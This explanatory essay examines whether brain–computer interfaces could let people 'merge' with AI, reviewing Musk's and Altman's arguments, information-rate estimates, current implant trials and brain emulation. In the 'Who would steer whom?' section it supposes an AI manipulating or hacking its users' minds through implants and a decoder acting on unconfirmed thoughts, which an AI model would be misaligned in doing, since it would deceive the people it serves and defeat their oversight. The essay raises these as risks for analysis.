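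In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk said an AI that communicates at terabits per second would find a conversation with a human "like talking to a tree". He hoped that implants might carry a megabit per second within about five years. That would still leave people far behind. An AI that handles a trillion bits per second is 100 billion times as fast as a person who manages ten, and would be a million times as fast as a person with a megabit link. Urban had raised a similar doubt in 2017. Musk answered that a faster link wouldn't solve every problem but was "directionally correct".

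His argument is weakest where he infers that an AI would become hostile because people communicate slowly. A program waiting for a slow reply can serve other users in the meantime, and the wait gives it no reason to harm anyone. The AI's goals matter more, and they depend largely on how its developers train it. A faster link would let a person give more instructions, but it wouldn't make the AI follow them.

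Musk's best answer is that the more intelligent part of a mind can serve the less intelligent part. He pointed out that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but works hard to satisfy it. In the same way, an AI might serve people because they are its "source of will".

The comparison shows that such an arrangement is possible. But the cortex and the limbic system share the same genes and die together, so evolution favoured brains in which they cooperate, whereas an AI in a data centre outlives its user. Musk's main example, that most human sex has nothing to do with having children, is also less reassuring than he intends. The desire for sex evolved because it led to children, and people then used their intelligence to satisfy it without having them. An AI devoted to pleasing people's limbic systems might similarly keep them happy while neglecting everything else they care about.

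### Altman's two species

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argued that if humans and AI both want to be the dominant species, they will come into conflict, because only one can be. He wanted "one team" whose members all cared about one another's well-being. He doubted that anyone could stop progress towards superhuman AI, so he saw two possible futures for people, merging with it or being its "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer and is then no longer needed.

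Altman had a very broad idea of merging. People could put electrodes in their brains, or they could "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the process had already started, because phones directed what people did, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines determined what they thought.

These examples mostly show machines influencing people. Altman admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist, and that he had become extremely addicted to the internet before he made an effort to fight it. He also said that people influence the machines by improving them, but only developers do that directly, and most users just get the result.

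That December, the blogger Alex Hudson replied that using a tool or deferring to it isn't merging with it, since by that standard crows, which also use tools, would be merging too. He also pointed out that Altman had assumed the machines would want to bring people with them.

Most of the argument depends on that assumption. Two species will fight for dominance only if both want it. If developers can build an AI that cares about people's well-being, people don't have to merge with it to prevent a war. If developers can't, it is hard to see how implanting electrodes in people or having friendly conversations with the AI would make it care.

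Separate organisms have sometimes become one. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. They now reproduce along with their host, so neither usually gains by harming the other. An AI model and its users are not linked in this way, because the company can copy the model whether or not a particular user thrives.

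Merged people would also have to compete with AIs that had no human partner. In chess, the human on a human-computer team contributed less and less as programs improved. If other work goes the same way, an AI that has to consult a person will lose to one that doesn't, and competition will favor removing the person. Laws could protect merged people by restraining the other AIs, but then the laws would be providing much of the protection that Altman expected from the merger.

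### Merge Labs and a change of emphasis

Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which aims to build such links. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) traces the company to a project at Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit research group that had developed an ultrasound system for brain imaging. OpenAI announced its investment on 15 January 2026. Bloomberg put the funding round at $252 million, while a source told TechCrunch it was $250 million. Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound, which would avoid putting implants into brain tissue.

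OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, which its chief executive, Altman, co-founded in a personal capacity with three researchers and two other entrepreneurs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives mainly practical reasons. It says that technology becomes more useful whenever people can express what they want more directly, and that BCIs would offer a "natural, human-centered way" to interact with AI. AI would in turn help to interpret the brain's noisy signals. The announcement does not mention rival species or claim that the devices would make AI safer.

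In other statements in 2026, Altman talked about keeping people in charge of AI. Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* quotes him saying the company wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not build "entities to replace them". OpenAI published a plan that called complete automation unfulfilling and dangerous. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* credits the plan to Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Altman said people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. In November, he called handing control to AI a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*.

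In the essay, people had to merge or fade away. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a third possibility in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which was to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI could then remain a tool and people could stay as they are. But if the limits are relative to what people can do, enhancing people would also raise the limits for AI, leaving the gap between them as wide as before.

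### How much a faster link would help

Suppose that a task takes an hour, and that a person spends 6 minutes of it exchanging information with a computer and 54 minutes thinking. An infinitely fast link would save the 6 minutes. The person would finish in 54 minutes and so work 60/54 = 1.11 times as fast, a gain of about 11 per cent. More generally, if input and output take up a share *s* of the time and the link becomes *k* times as fast,

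speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

As *k* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *s*). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

| How the person spends the time | Total now | Total with an infinitely fast link | Speed-up from the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes communicating, 54 thinking | 60 minutes | 54 minutes | 1.11 |
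| 30 minutes communicating, 30 thinking | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 54 minutes communicating, 6 thinking | 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 |
| 6 minutes communicating, 9 thinking, after an AI takes over the other 45 | 15 minutes | 9 minutes | 1.67 |

A BCI can make a big difference to a paralysed person who has to spell out messages letter by letter, because communicating may take up nearly all of their time. A programmer trying to find a bug spends a much smaller share of their time communicating. For a BCI to make anyone a thousand times as fast, communication would have to take up at least 99.9 per cent of their time.

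In the last row, an AI does 45 minutes of the person's thinking in an instant. This alone makes the task four times as fast. Communication now takes up two-fifths of the remaining time, so a faster link brings a bigger gain than before. The link becomes more valuable as the person does less of the thinking, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's hope that the link would keep people involved.

The calculation assumes that people go on thinking as they do now. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the technology policy writer Dean Ball compared AI with writing. Writing by hand is slower than speaking, but it lets people look at their thoughts and follow longer chains of reasoning than they could keep in their heads. Ball thinks devices that read and stimulate the brain might have a similar effect, for example by making people aware of connections between their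 ideas. That would improve the 54 minutes of thinking, so the gains could be much larger than 11 per cent. But they would come from better thinking rather than a faster connection, and Ball allows that a breakthrough in ordinary user interfaces might be enough.

### Ten bits per second

Musk also assumes that people have far more to send than their thumbs can manage. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how much information people's behaviour contains, counting only differences that matter to the task. For example, an expert typist produces two words a second, at about five characters each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

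2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

To test whether finger movements were slowing people down, they looked at competitors who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One competitor set a record of 12.78 seconds, about 5.5 of which went to studying the cube. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. If the hands had then solved the cube instantly, the whole attempt would have been only 2.3 times as fast.

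Other activities ranged from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with speech at 39. Ten bits per second is therefore a rough figure, but Musk's megabit per second is 20,000 times the top of the range. Zheng and Meister call his belief that inner life is much faster "the Musk illusion". People could think or do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as if they could do them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead.

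One of Musk's own figures supports this. He told Fridman that people average less than one bit per second of communication over a whole day. They can speak far faster than that, so they must spend most of the day not communicating, and their top speed can't be what usually limits them.

Zheng and Meister measured behaviour, so they could have missed a faster stream of thought that never reaches the muscles. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told *The New York Times* (Zimmer, 2024) that counting the body's unconscious control signals would give a far higher rate, but he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks. Unconscious signals such as those that control balance are of little use to an AI. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) treats the size of any hidden stream as an open question, but doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster than behaviour, because the brain evolved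 to control a body that moves at a certain pace.

Matt Angle runs Paradromics, a brain implant company with a commercial interest in the answer. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he conceded that if the estimate is right, a 1959 telephone modem could transmit everything a person wants to do. He explained that an implant might still need many electrodes, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a short number plate.

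Angle also argued that people want more from a brain-computer link than getting tasks done. In a game he invented, players throw a basketball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each throw takes only a one-bit decision, but a player who just thought "left" while a robot threw the ball would miss the fun. This is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost their sight or movement, but it isn't evidence that implants could help anyone keep up with AI.

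A link might also carry things that are hard to put into words. Vikash Gilja, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, suggests in Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023) that Musk imagines sending a mental picture straight into another person's brain. An architect might find that easier than describing a shape. But mental pictures often contain less detail than they seem to; most people who picture a tiger, for example, can't count its stripes.

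In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published two years before Musk founded Neuralink, Nick Bostrom doubted the value of implants for healthy people. He noted that the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second. The slow part is making sense of the information, which an implant wouldn't speed up. Each brain also represents ideas in its own way, so a computer couldn't copy a book into someone's memory. Implant surgery can cause infections and bleeding, and people can get most of the same benefits from a device outside the head. If Merge Labs succeeds, it will weaken Bostrom's objection to surgery but not the others.

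### Who would steer whom?

A faster connection to an AI could let a person give it more detailed instructions, but the AI would still control its own actions. To control an AI, a person must find out what it is doing, judge whether that is acceptable and be able to stop it. Someone who thinks at tens of bits per second can check only a tiny sample of what a machine does at a trillion bits per second, so they would have to give general instructions and trust the AI with the details, much as people do now with a keyboard.

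In some proposed devices, an AI would also help decide what the user's instructions were. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, described joining Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain signals, recorded without surgery, into text. Bashkansky expects AI to become a "natural, joyful extension of you" and imagines a working morning in 2027. The user is confused by the labels on a chart but has only a vague reaction to it. Conduit's model uses its knowledge of language, and of what the user might say, to turn this reaction into a request for clearer labels, which it sends automatically. Later, the user makes coffee and thinks briefly about a lunch guest, and the AI decides to update another chart for the lunch.

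Here it is hard to say who decided to update the second chart. Jiang argues that a decoded thought counts as a person's message only when the person has selected and confirmed it, because the brain prepares many words and actions that it never uses. Confirming takes time. Zheng and Meister put reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, so someone who read every message before approving it could send messages about three or four times as fast as a typist, or roughly at the speed of speech. Sending messages automatically would be faster only because nobody would be checking them.

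A further risk of devices that send signals into the brain is that hackers might change people's beliefs or votes without their noticing, as Urban warned. A superintelligent AI would be a much better hacker than any human. Vinge's imaginary prisoner had only a narrow data link to slow-thinking masters and had to win them over with helpful advice. A brain implant could give an AI in that position direct access to its masters' minds. A device that only reads brain signals avoids this danger, though an AI could still persuade its user through an ordinary screen.

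Musk wants the AI to feel like part of the person. When it solved a problem, the user would think "I got it", and a disagreement with it would feel like an internal debate. That might be pleasant, but if the AI's suggestions felt like their own ideas, people wouldn't know which ones to check.

Ball suggests that an AI with enough data from someone's brain might express that person's wishes better than they could themselves. This would help a well-meaning AI serve people, but it wouldn't make an unwilling AI follow their wishes.

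Musk's hope of spreading power among billions of people is a stronger defence, at least against a dictator or a company that tries to monopolise AI. But it works only if the AIs are independent of one another. If two billion people were split evenly among four models, a fault in one model, or an order from its owner, could affect 500 million of them at once. Ball also worries that people who don't want to merge may be unable to opt out, because the pressure to keep up would be too strong.

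### Making people more intelligent first

Musk rejected genetic enhancement because he thought there wasn't enough time for it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide halt to the development of more advanced AI. They suggest that the delay could provide time to make some people intelligent enough to work out how to build AI safely.

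Their proposal targets the 54 minutes of thinking, while Musk's targets the 6 minutes of communication. A more intelligent researcher might notice a flaw in a safety plan that others would miss even if they could communicate faster. Enhanced people would also start with human values, which nobody yet knows how to give a machine reliably. But Vinge feared that enhancement would amplify human competitiveness as well, and very intelligent people have built terrible weapons. Some enhanced people might use their new ability to break the halt.

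The project would also be slow. If parents began using genetic methods to have more intelligent children in 2027, the eldest would turn 20 in about 2048 and would then need several years of training. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but nobody has shown how to raise an adult's intelligence by a large amount. The halt might have to last for decades, and every country able to build advanced AI would have to respect it. Musk, and Altman in 2017, thought nobody could stop AI. If they were right, the enhanced children would grow up too late to help. If a long halt is possible, researchers of ordinary ability could also spend those decades on AI safety, so enhancement would need to add something that the extra time couldn't.

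### Emulating brains first

Another strategy is to develop brain emulations before superintelligent AI. Hanson treated this order of events mainly as a forecast, but Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* whether people should try to bring it about. An accurate emulation of a kind and careful person should share that person's values, and its makers would have a fair idea of what it could do. It could also work on AI safety much faster than a person.

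Bostrom also saw serious drawbacks. Researchers trying to emulate brains might learn enough to build a brain-like AI before they could copy a whole person. Such an AI could have many of the brain's abilities without any particular person's values. If emulations did come first, somebody would probably still build superintelligent AI later, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one.

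Some invented figures show how much depends on these drawbacks. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. Introducing emulations carries a 10 per cent risk, and with their help, the later transition to AI carries only 15 per cent. The chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5 per cent, so the total risk falls to 23.5 per cent. Now suppose that the attempt has a one-in-four chance of producing brain-like AI instead, which carries a 50 per cent risk. The total is then

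(0.25 × 50%) + (0.75 × 23.5%) = 30.1%

and the strategy is no safer than going straight to AI.

Emulation would also have to arrive in time. By 2026 AI was helping to speed up its own development, while nobody had emulated a human brain. For emulation to come first, there would have to be a long halt to AI, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose. The halt would have to let brain research continue but stop anyone from using the results to build brain-like AI, even though the same discoveries could help with both emulation and AI.

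## What can brain–computer interfaces do now?

By December 2026, brain implants had let dozens of paralysed people control a cursor, type or speak through a computer, and one man had used his to keep a full-time job. These implants read signals from the brain and send little or nothing back. Healthy people can do the same things at least as fast with their hands and voices. Companies hoping to sell devices to healthy people wanted to avoid open-skull surgery, but their alternatives were still at an early stage.

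### From electrode to word

The most thoroughly documented results come from the University of California, Davis. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023. He could still move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, but only people who knew his speech well could interpret it. That summer surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Wires connect them to sockets on his skull, and the system turns his attempts to speak into words as follows:

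1. The man tries to say a sentence. His muscles no longer produce clear words, but the neurons that should direct them still fire.
2. Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second. A computer counts the sharp dips caused by firing neurons and measures the strength of the signal, which gives two numbers per electrode every 20 milliseconds.
3. A neural network, trained on sentences he attempted earlier, uses these numbers to estimate which of the 39 basic sounds of English he is trying to make. It updates the estimate every 80 milliseconds.
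4. Language models find the likeliest sequence of words, from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and the computer can read them out in an imitation of his voice before the illness.

To move a cursor, he imagines moving his right hand, and a separate decoder converts the same electrodes' signals into movements and clicks.

Each second, the system turns about 7.7 million electrode measurements into roughly one word. This fits Angle's point that an implant may need many electrodes to pick up a short message.

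### Why writing to the brain is harder

A decoder can learn from examples. Researchers show the man a sentence, he tries to say it, and the network adjusts until its output matches the sentence. The decoder doesn't need signals from every neuron involved, because many neurons carry overlapping information about the same movement. If the decoder still gets a sound wrong, the language model may correct the word, and the user can see any remaining error.

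A device that writes to the brain has to produce the right activity instead of recognising it. For most thoughts, nobody knows what that activity is, and it may differ between people. Current from an electrode also excites many nearby cells, including some with other functions. Often only the user can tell whether the result was right, and only after experiencing it.

Writing information into the brain works best where the brain's code is simple. Cochlear implants let many deaf people follow speech with about two dozen electrodes or fewer, because each position along the inner ear corresponds to a pitch. Vision is harder. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page for 2026 listed its device-control and speech trials as active but its vision trial as upcoming, after a first implant in a blind cat named Kaya. Kurzweil's plan to add layers to the neocortex would require writing abstract ideas into the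 brain, and nobody has found a map of those ideas comparable to the ear's map of pitch.

### How accurate is the speech implant?

When the man read sentences from a screen, the best decoder got 99.2 per cent of the words right. It was less accurate in everyday use, where he rated 53.3 per cent of his 183,060 sentences as completely correct and 26.1 per cent as mostly correct, and fixed another 12.9 per cent himself. The remaining 8 per cent or so were wrong.

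Part of the gap arises because one figure counts words and the other counts whole sentences. His sentences averaged 10.7 words. If every word had an independent 99.2 per cent chance of being right, the share of perfect sentences would be

0.992^10.7 = 92 per cent

That would fall to 53 per cent if accuracy per word were about 94 per cent, or one error in every 17 words instead of one in 125. This is a rough estimate, since errors probably cluster in difficult sentences.

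His speed and accuracy also depended on how he spoke. When he tried to speak aloud, he scored above 99 per cent at about 31 words a minute. Mouthing the words silently was less tiring and raised his speed in tests to about 50 words a minute, but lowered his accuracy to 96.5 per cent. Errors can be hard for a listener to spot because the language model makes them sound fluent. For example, one sentence that he rated mostly correct read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

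For him the implant was still a great improvement. He averaged 56 words a minute in daily life, compared with between six and seven through an interpreter or with a head-controlled mouse. For the first nine months a researcher had to set up the equipment. Once his carers were allowed to do this, he used it on 364 of the next 397 days, and his total use passed 3,800 hours. In Springer Nature Communities' *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, the man, Casey, recalls his elation when the speech decoder first worked but calls it "half of the puzzle", because he also needed a mouse to work independently.

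Cursor control was less impressive. On a grid of 196 small squares, the paralysed man reached 2.9 bits per second with his implanted electrodes, equivalent to choosing the right square about every 2.6 seconds. With an eye tracker, which uses a camera outside the head, he reached only 0.8 bits per second. On a grid of 36 larger squares, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.6 bits per second compared with 1.7 for the implant, and he usually chose it to press the system's own on-screen buttons.

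More than 90 per cent of the electrodes in each array still detected firing neurons after 19 months. But Card and colleagues had only one participant, so they can't tell how well the system would work for others. The wires pass through his skin, and the computers fill a cart that kept him from using the system outside his home.

Other researchers in the BrainGate consortium, which ran this trial, have decoded attempted typing. According to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), two people attempted finger movements as if at a keyboard, after calibrating the device with as few as 30 sentences. The faster one reached 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* adds that this person had a spinal cord injury and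 could still speak, so dictation software might have been quicker. The other participant typed more slowly, but had ALS and could not speak, so could not use dictation instead.

### Neuralink and Synchron

Neuralink's coin-sized implant sends its signals by radio, with no wires through the skin. As Vance describes the operation, a surgeon removes a circle of skull and a robot sews fine threads carrying the electrodes into the motor cortex. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, received the implant in January 2024. He had been paralysed from the neck down since 2016 and had controlled a computer with a stick in his mouth.

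The early hardware was unreliable. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported Musk's estimate that only 10 to 15 per cent of Arbaugh's electrodes were working, and about 400 of the 1,024 worked in the second patient. Cursor speeds have still risen. Stanford researchers set a record of 3.7 bits per second in 2017. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives Neuralink's figures from January, when the company had 21 participants. A participant named Nick passed 10 bits per second in his first week, compared with 8 to 10 for healthy people using a mouse.

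These are the company's own measurements, and scores from different tests are hard to compare. The UC Davis participant's cursor score fell from 2.9 to 1.7 bits per second only because the grid had fewer squares. Still, if Neuralink's figures are right, its best users can move a cursor about as well as a healthy person with a mouse. The company has also begun to decode speech. Myle reported in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that one patient's implant had produced speech in the patient's voice from before the illness, though Neuralink had yet to publish peer-reviewed data.

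On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial called LINK (Dent 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is the late-stage test of safety and effectiveness that a company normally needs before it can apply to sell a device. LINK will test whether people with ALS become more independent when they can move a cursor, type and operate other equipment by thought (Faisal 2026, *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial*).

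By then Neuralink had more than 30 participants. Silverman pointed out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA had approved the trial, not the implant, and that the company hadn't said how many people would take part or how long the trial would last. China may be further ahead. Live in the Future, a technology blog, reports that in March 2026 the Chinese regulator approved the sale of an implant by Neuracle Technology for adults with spinal cord injuries in the neck.

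Synchron, another American company, implants its device without opening the skull. Doctors thread the Stentrode, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the motor cortex. It expands against the vein wall and records brain signals through it. A lead connects it to a receiver under the skin below the collarbone. Because the electrodes are few and lie outside the brain tissue, they pick up a coarser signal than Neuralink's. A user learns to produce a few distinct, repeatable thoughts, and software treats each one as a switch press. Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) describes a man with ALS who used his implant to open apps and write text on an iPad.

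*Technological Advances and Medical Applications of Implantable Electronic Devices* reports that four severely paralysed patients in Synchron's Australian trial used the device at home and had no serious device-related complications in up to 12 months. Implants also compete with eye trackers for such patients. *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode* describes the first two recipients in the American trial, who could not speak or move their limbs but could both already operate a computer with an eye tracker. Synchron was still preparing its own pivotal trial in June 2026.

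### Devices for healthy people

Merge Labs is trying ultrasound because few people who can use a mouse would accept brain surgery to replace it. In January 2026 its founders told Core Memory (*OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*) that they would first explore using ultrasound to detect what neurons are doing, together with proteins that strengthen the neurons' signals. They stressed that the work was at a very early stage.

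Without such proteins, ultrasound detects neurons only indirectly. Active neurons draw more blood, and the sound waves scatter off the blood cells. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, reports a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre, which is very fine for a scan. But blood flow lags behind the neurons by one to two seconds. If a device got one independent reading every two seconds, each reading would have to pick out one intention from about a million (2²⁰) to match the ten bits per second of an expert typist. Merge's proteins might remove the delay if they respond to the neurons directly.

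But the brain's cells would have to contain those proteins, and gene therapy is the most likely way to put them there. Researchers at Caltech, where the Merge co-founder Mikhail Shapiro has his laboratory, have done related work in mice. Offord's *A Noninvasive Way to Control Individual Brain Regions* describes how they combined ultrasound, genetic engineering and synthetic drugs to switch chosen neurons on and off. That method might suit a treatment for a brain disease, but a drug acts far too slowly to carry a conversation. A device that relies on gene therapy can also leave the skull intact and still involve a lasting change to the brain, which healthy people may be reluctant to accept.

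Other companies are also working on ultrasound. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reported that Bridge Neurotech had raised $13.5 million to read the brain without surgery, using chips it will license from a maker of medical scanners. In June, Aleph published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. Its *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) argues that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, whereas ultrasound could record a million separate points throughout it. This is a good argument for ultrasound if thoughts are spread widely across the brain. But each point would cover almost 100,000 neurons on average, and Aleph has so far shown that it can map blood vessels, not that it can decode thoughts. The best decoding with ultrasound has required removing part of the skull.

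Subsense, a Californian start-up, plans to have users inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, much as they would an allergy spray. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons in chosen areas of the brain. Kurzweil joined the company as an adviser in September 2026, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). He said that smartphones slow people's access to AI and that the ultimate aim was to merge the phone with the brain.

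The idea resembles the nanobots that Kurzweil had expected people to swallow or inject by about 2030, except that these particles depend on the cap to control them. Subsense had raised $27 million and was testing parts of the technology, partly on mice. The cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up. The company must still show that enough particles reach the right neurons, that the coils can detect a useful signal through the skull, and that the particles do no harm if they stay in the brain. It hopes to treat patients before selling to consumers, so Kurzweil's date looks out of reach.

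### Measured against Vinge

In 1993 Vinge thought that a link of 100 bits per second would help stroke patients and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry 1 megabit per second. Today's implants have reached 100 bits per second if each letter counts as the eight bits a computer commonly uses to store it, but not if it counts as the roughly one bit of information it adds.

| | Characters per second | Bits per second, at 8 per character | Bits per second, at 1 per character |
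|---|---|---|---|
| Typing implant, faster user | 1.8 | 15 | 1.8 |
| Speech implant, everyday average | 4.7 | 37 | 4.7 |
| Expert typist with a keyboard | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Vinge's slow link, if it carried text | 12.5 | 100 | 12.5 |

By a generous count, the speech implant has reached a little over a third of Vinge's lower figure of 100 bits per second, and Neuralink's cursor, at just over 10, has reached about a tenth. Vinge was right about who would benefit first, but he overestimated the speed they would need, since Casey held down a job with a link well below 100 bits per second.

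One device has exceeded 100 bits per second. Paradromics claims on its *Clinical Study* page that its implant reaches more than 200, with a delay of 56 milliseconds, but the company measured this in sheep. The result shows how much information the hardware can extract from a brain, not how much a person could deliberately send. If people can choose only about ten bits' worth of actions each second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, a faster implant would use most of its capacity to reduce errors.

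A megabit per second is much further away, at 5,000 times the sheep result and about 27,000 times the speech implant's rate, even on the generous count. Vinge also had in mind a link through the visual system, where the hard part is sending information into the brain. In a healthy person, the eye already does this faster than such a link would.

### More than a keyboard?

None of these trials tested whether a BCI gives a healthy person more ability than a keyboard, a screen and an AI assistant, because their participants were paralysed. The speeds suggest that a healthy person would usually be worse off with a BCI. An expert typist produces about 120 words a minute, more than twice the speech implant's average, and corrects mistakes more easily. A Neuralink user can at best roughly match somebody with a mouse. The AI that makes decoding possible doesn't give the implant an advantage either,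 because a keyboard user can have the same language models complete sentences or do the work for them.

To test the merger idea properly, researchers would give healthy volunteers the same tasks and AI assistant, and randomly assign each volunteer a BCI or a keyboard. They would then compare the speed and quality of the work, including the time spent on calibration and correction. To support the strongest version of the idea, they would also have to show that volunteers could solve problems with the BCI that they couldn't solve by reading the AI's answer on a screen.

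Even if LINK succeeds completely, it can show only that people with ALS regain useful abilities and that the risks are worth taking for them. It won't settle whether the implant is worth the risk for people without such disabilities. Someone who types with a stick in the mouth may reasonably accept brain surgery to get a working cursor, but someone with two good hands would run the same surgical risk and gain almost nothing.

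That risk is also hard to estimate from so few people. If the true chance of a serious complication is *p*, the chance that *n* patients all avoid one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With four patients and no complications, as in Synchron's Australian trial, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on *p* is 53 per cent. Neuralink claimed, in a Reuters report republished by Radio USA, that it had had no serious device-related complications. If that has held for 30 recipients, the limit is still about 10 per cent. Healthy customers might reasonably demand a risk below one in a thousand, and to show that, a company would need about 3,000 implants without a serious complication.

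## How far has brain emulation got?

By December 2026 scientists had complete wiring maps of a worm and a fruit fly. A simple computer model built on the fly's map could predict some of the fly's behaviour, but nobody had reproduced the full behaviour of either animal. The largest detailed map of any part of a mammal's brain covered a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain. Mapping has become far cheaper since the 1980s, but a map doesn't show how strongly neurons affect one another or how experience changes them.

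### Three tasks

In their 2008 study, Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into three tasks:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the images must show details of about 5 nanometres.
2. **Turning the scan into a model.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses, identifies what type of cell it is, and estimates how it responds to signals.
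3. **Running the model.** A computer works out what every part does from moment to moment. A simulated body and surroundings supply sensations and respond to the brain's commands.

The result should be an emulation, which works by the same internal steps as the brain, not just a simulation that gives similar results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Like Moravec's wearable mimic, the model would lack any memories missing from its records.

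The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much detail it must include. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated this by multiplying the number of things to track by the computation each one takes per update and the number of updates per second.

| What the model tracks | Number of items | Operations per item | Updates per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
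| Each neuron's spikes | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²⁵ |
| Every molecule | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

(The figures for spikes actually multiply to 10¹⁹, but a factor of ten matters little here.) From the top row to the bottom, the number of items grows by 12 powers of ten, the work per item by 3 and the updates by 13, a total of 28. Even the top row is a hundred times Moravec's 1988 estimate.

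Most experts at the workshop behind the study expected that an emulation would have to model the brain in a level of detail somewhere between neurons' spikes and chemical concentrations. The most detailed model in that range would need ten million times as much computing power as the least detailed. Supercomputers became powerful enough for the least detailed in 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that if modelling voltages and currents were enough, a human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

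They also had to assume that details below some level don't affect the result. A programmer, for example, can ignore the exact current in each transistor because only the ones and zeros matter. But in a turbulent river, small eddies keep altering large ones, so predicting the large ones requires tracking the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is not feasible if brains are like rivers in this respect.

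### Why a worm is still hard

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has some 300 neurons. Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed images. They combined slices from five worms and found about 5,000 chemical synapses, along with 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

An ordinary computer can easily run a model of that size, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate. The results have been modest. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, produced a virtual worm that crawls, but its neurons send commands to the body without receiving sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, adds this feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards a chemical source as a real worm does. However,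 its makers checked the electrical behaviour of only five neurons against recordings, and they adjusted the connections until the network's activity looked right.

These adjustments were necessary because measurements are scarce. To record a worm neuron's voltage directly, a researcher has to hold the animal still, cut it open and work on one or very few cells at a time. Researchers can use microscopes to observe about half the neurons at once in a moving worm, but the imaging is too slow to catch fast signals, and the worm keeps bending.

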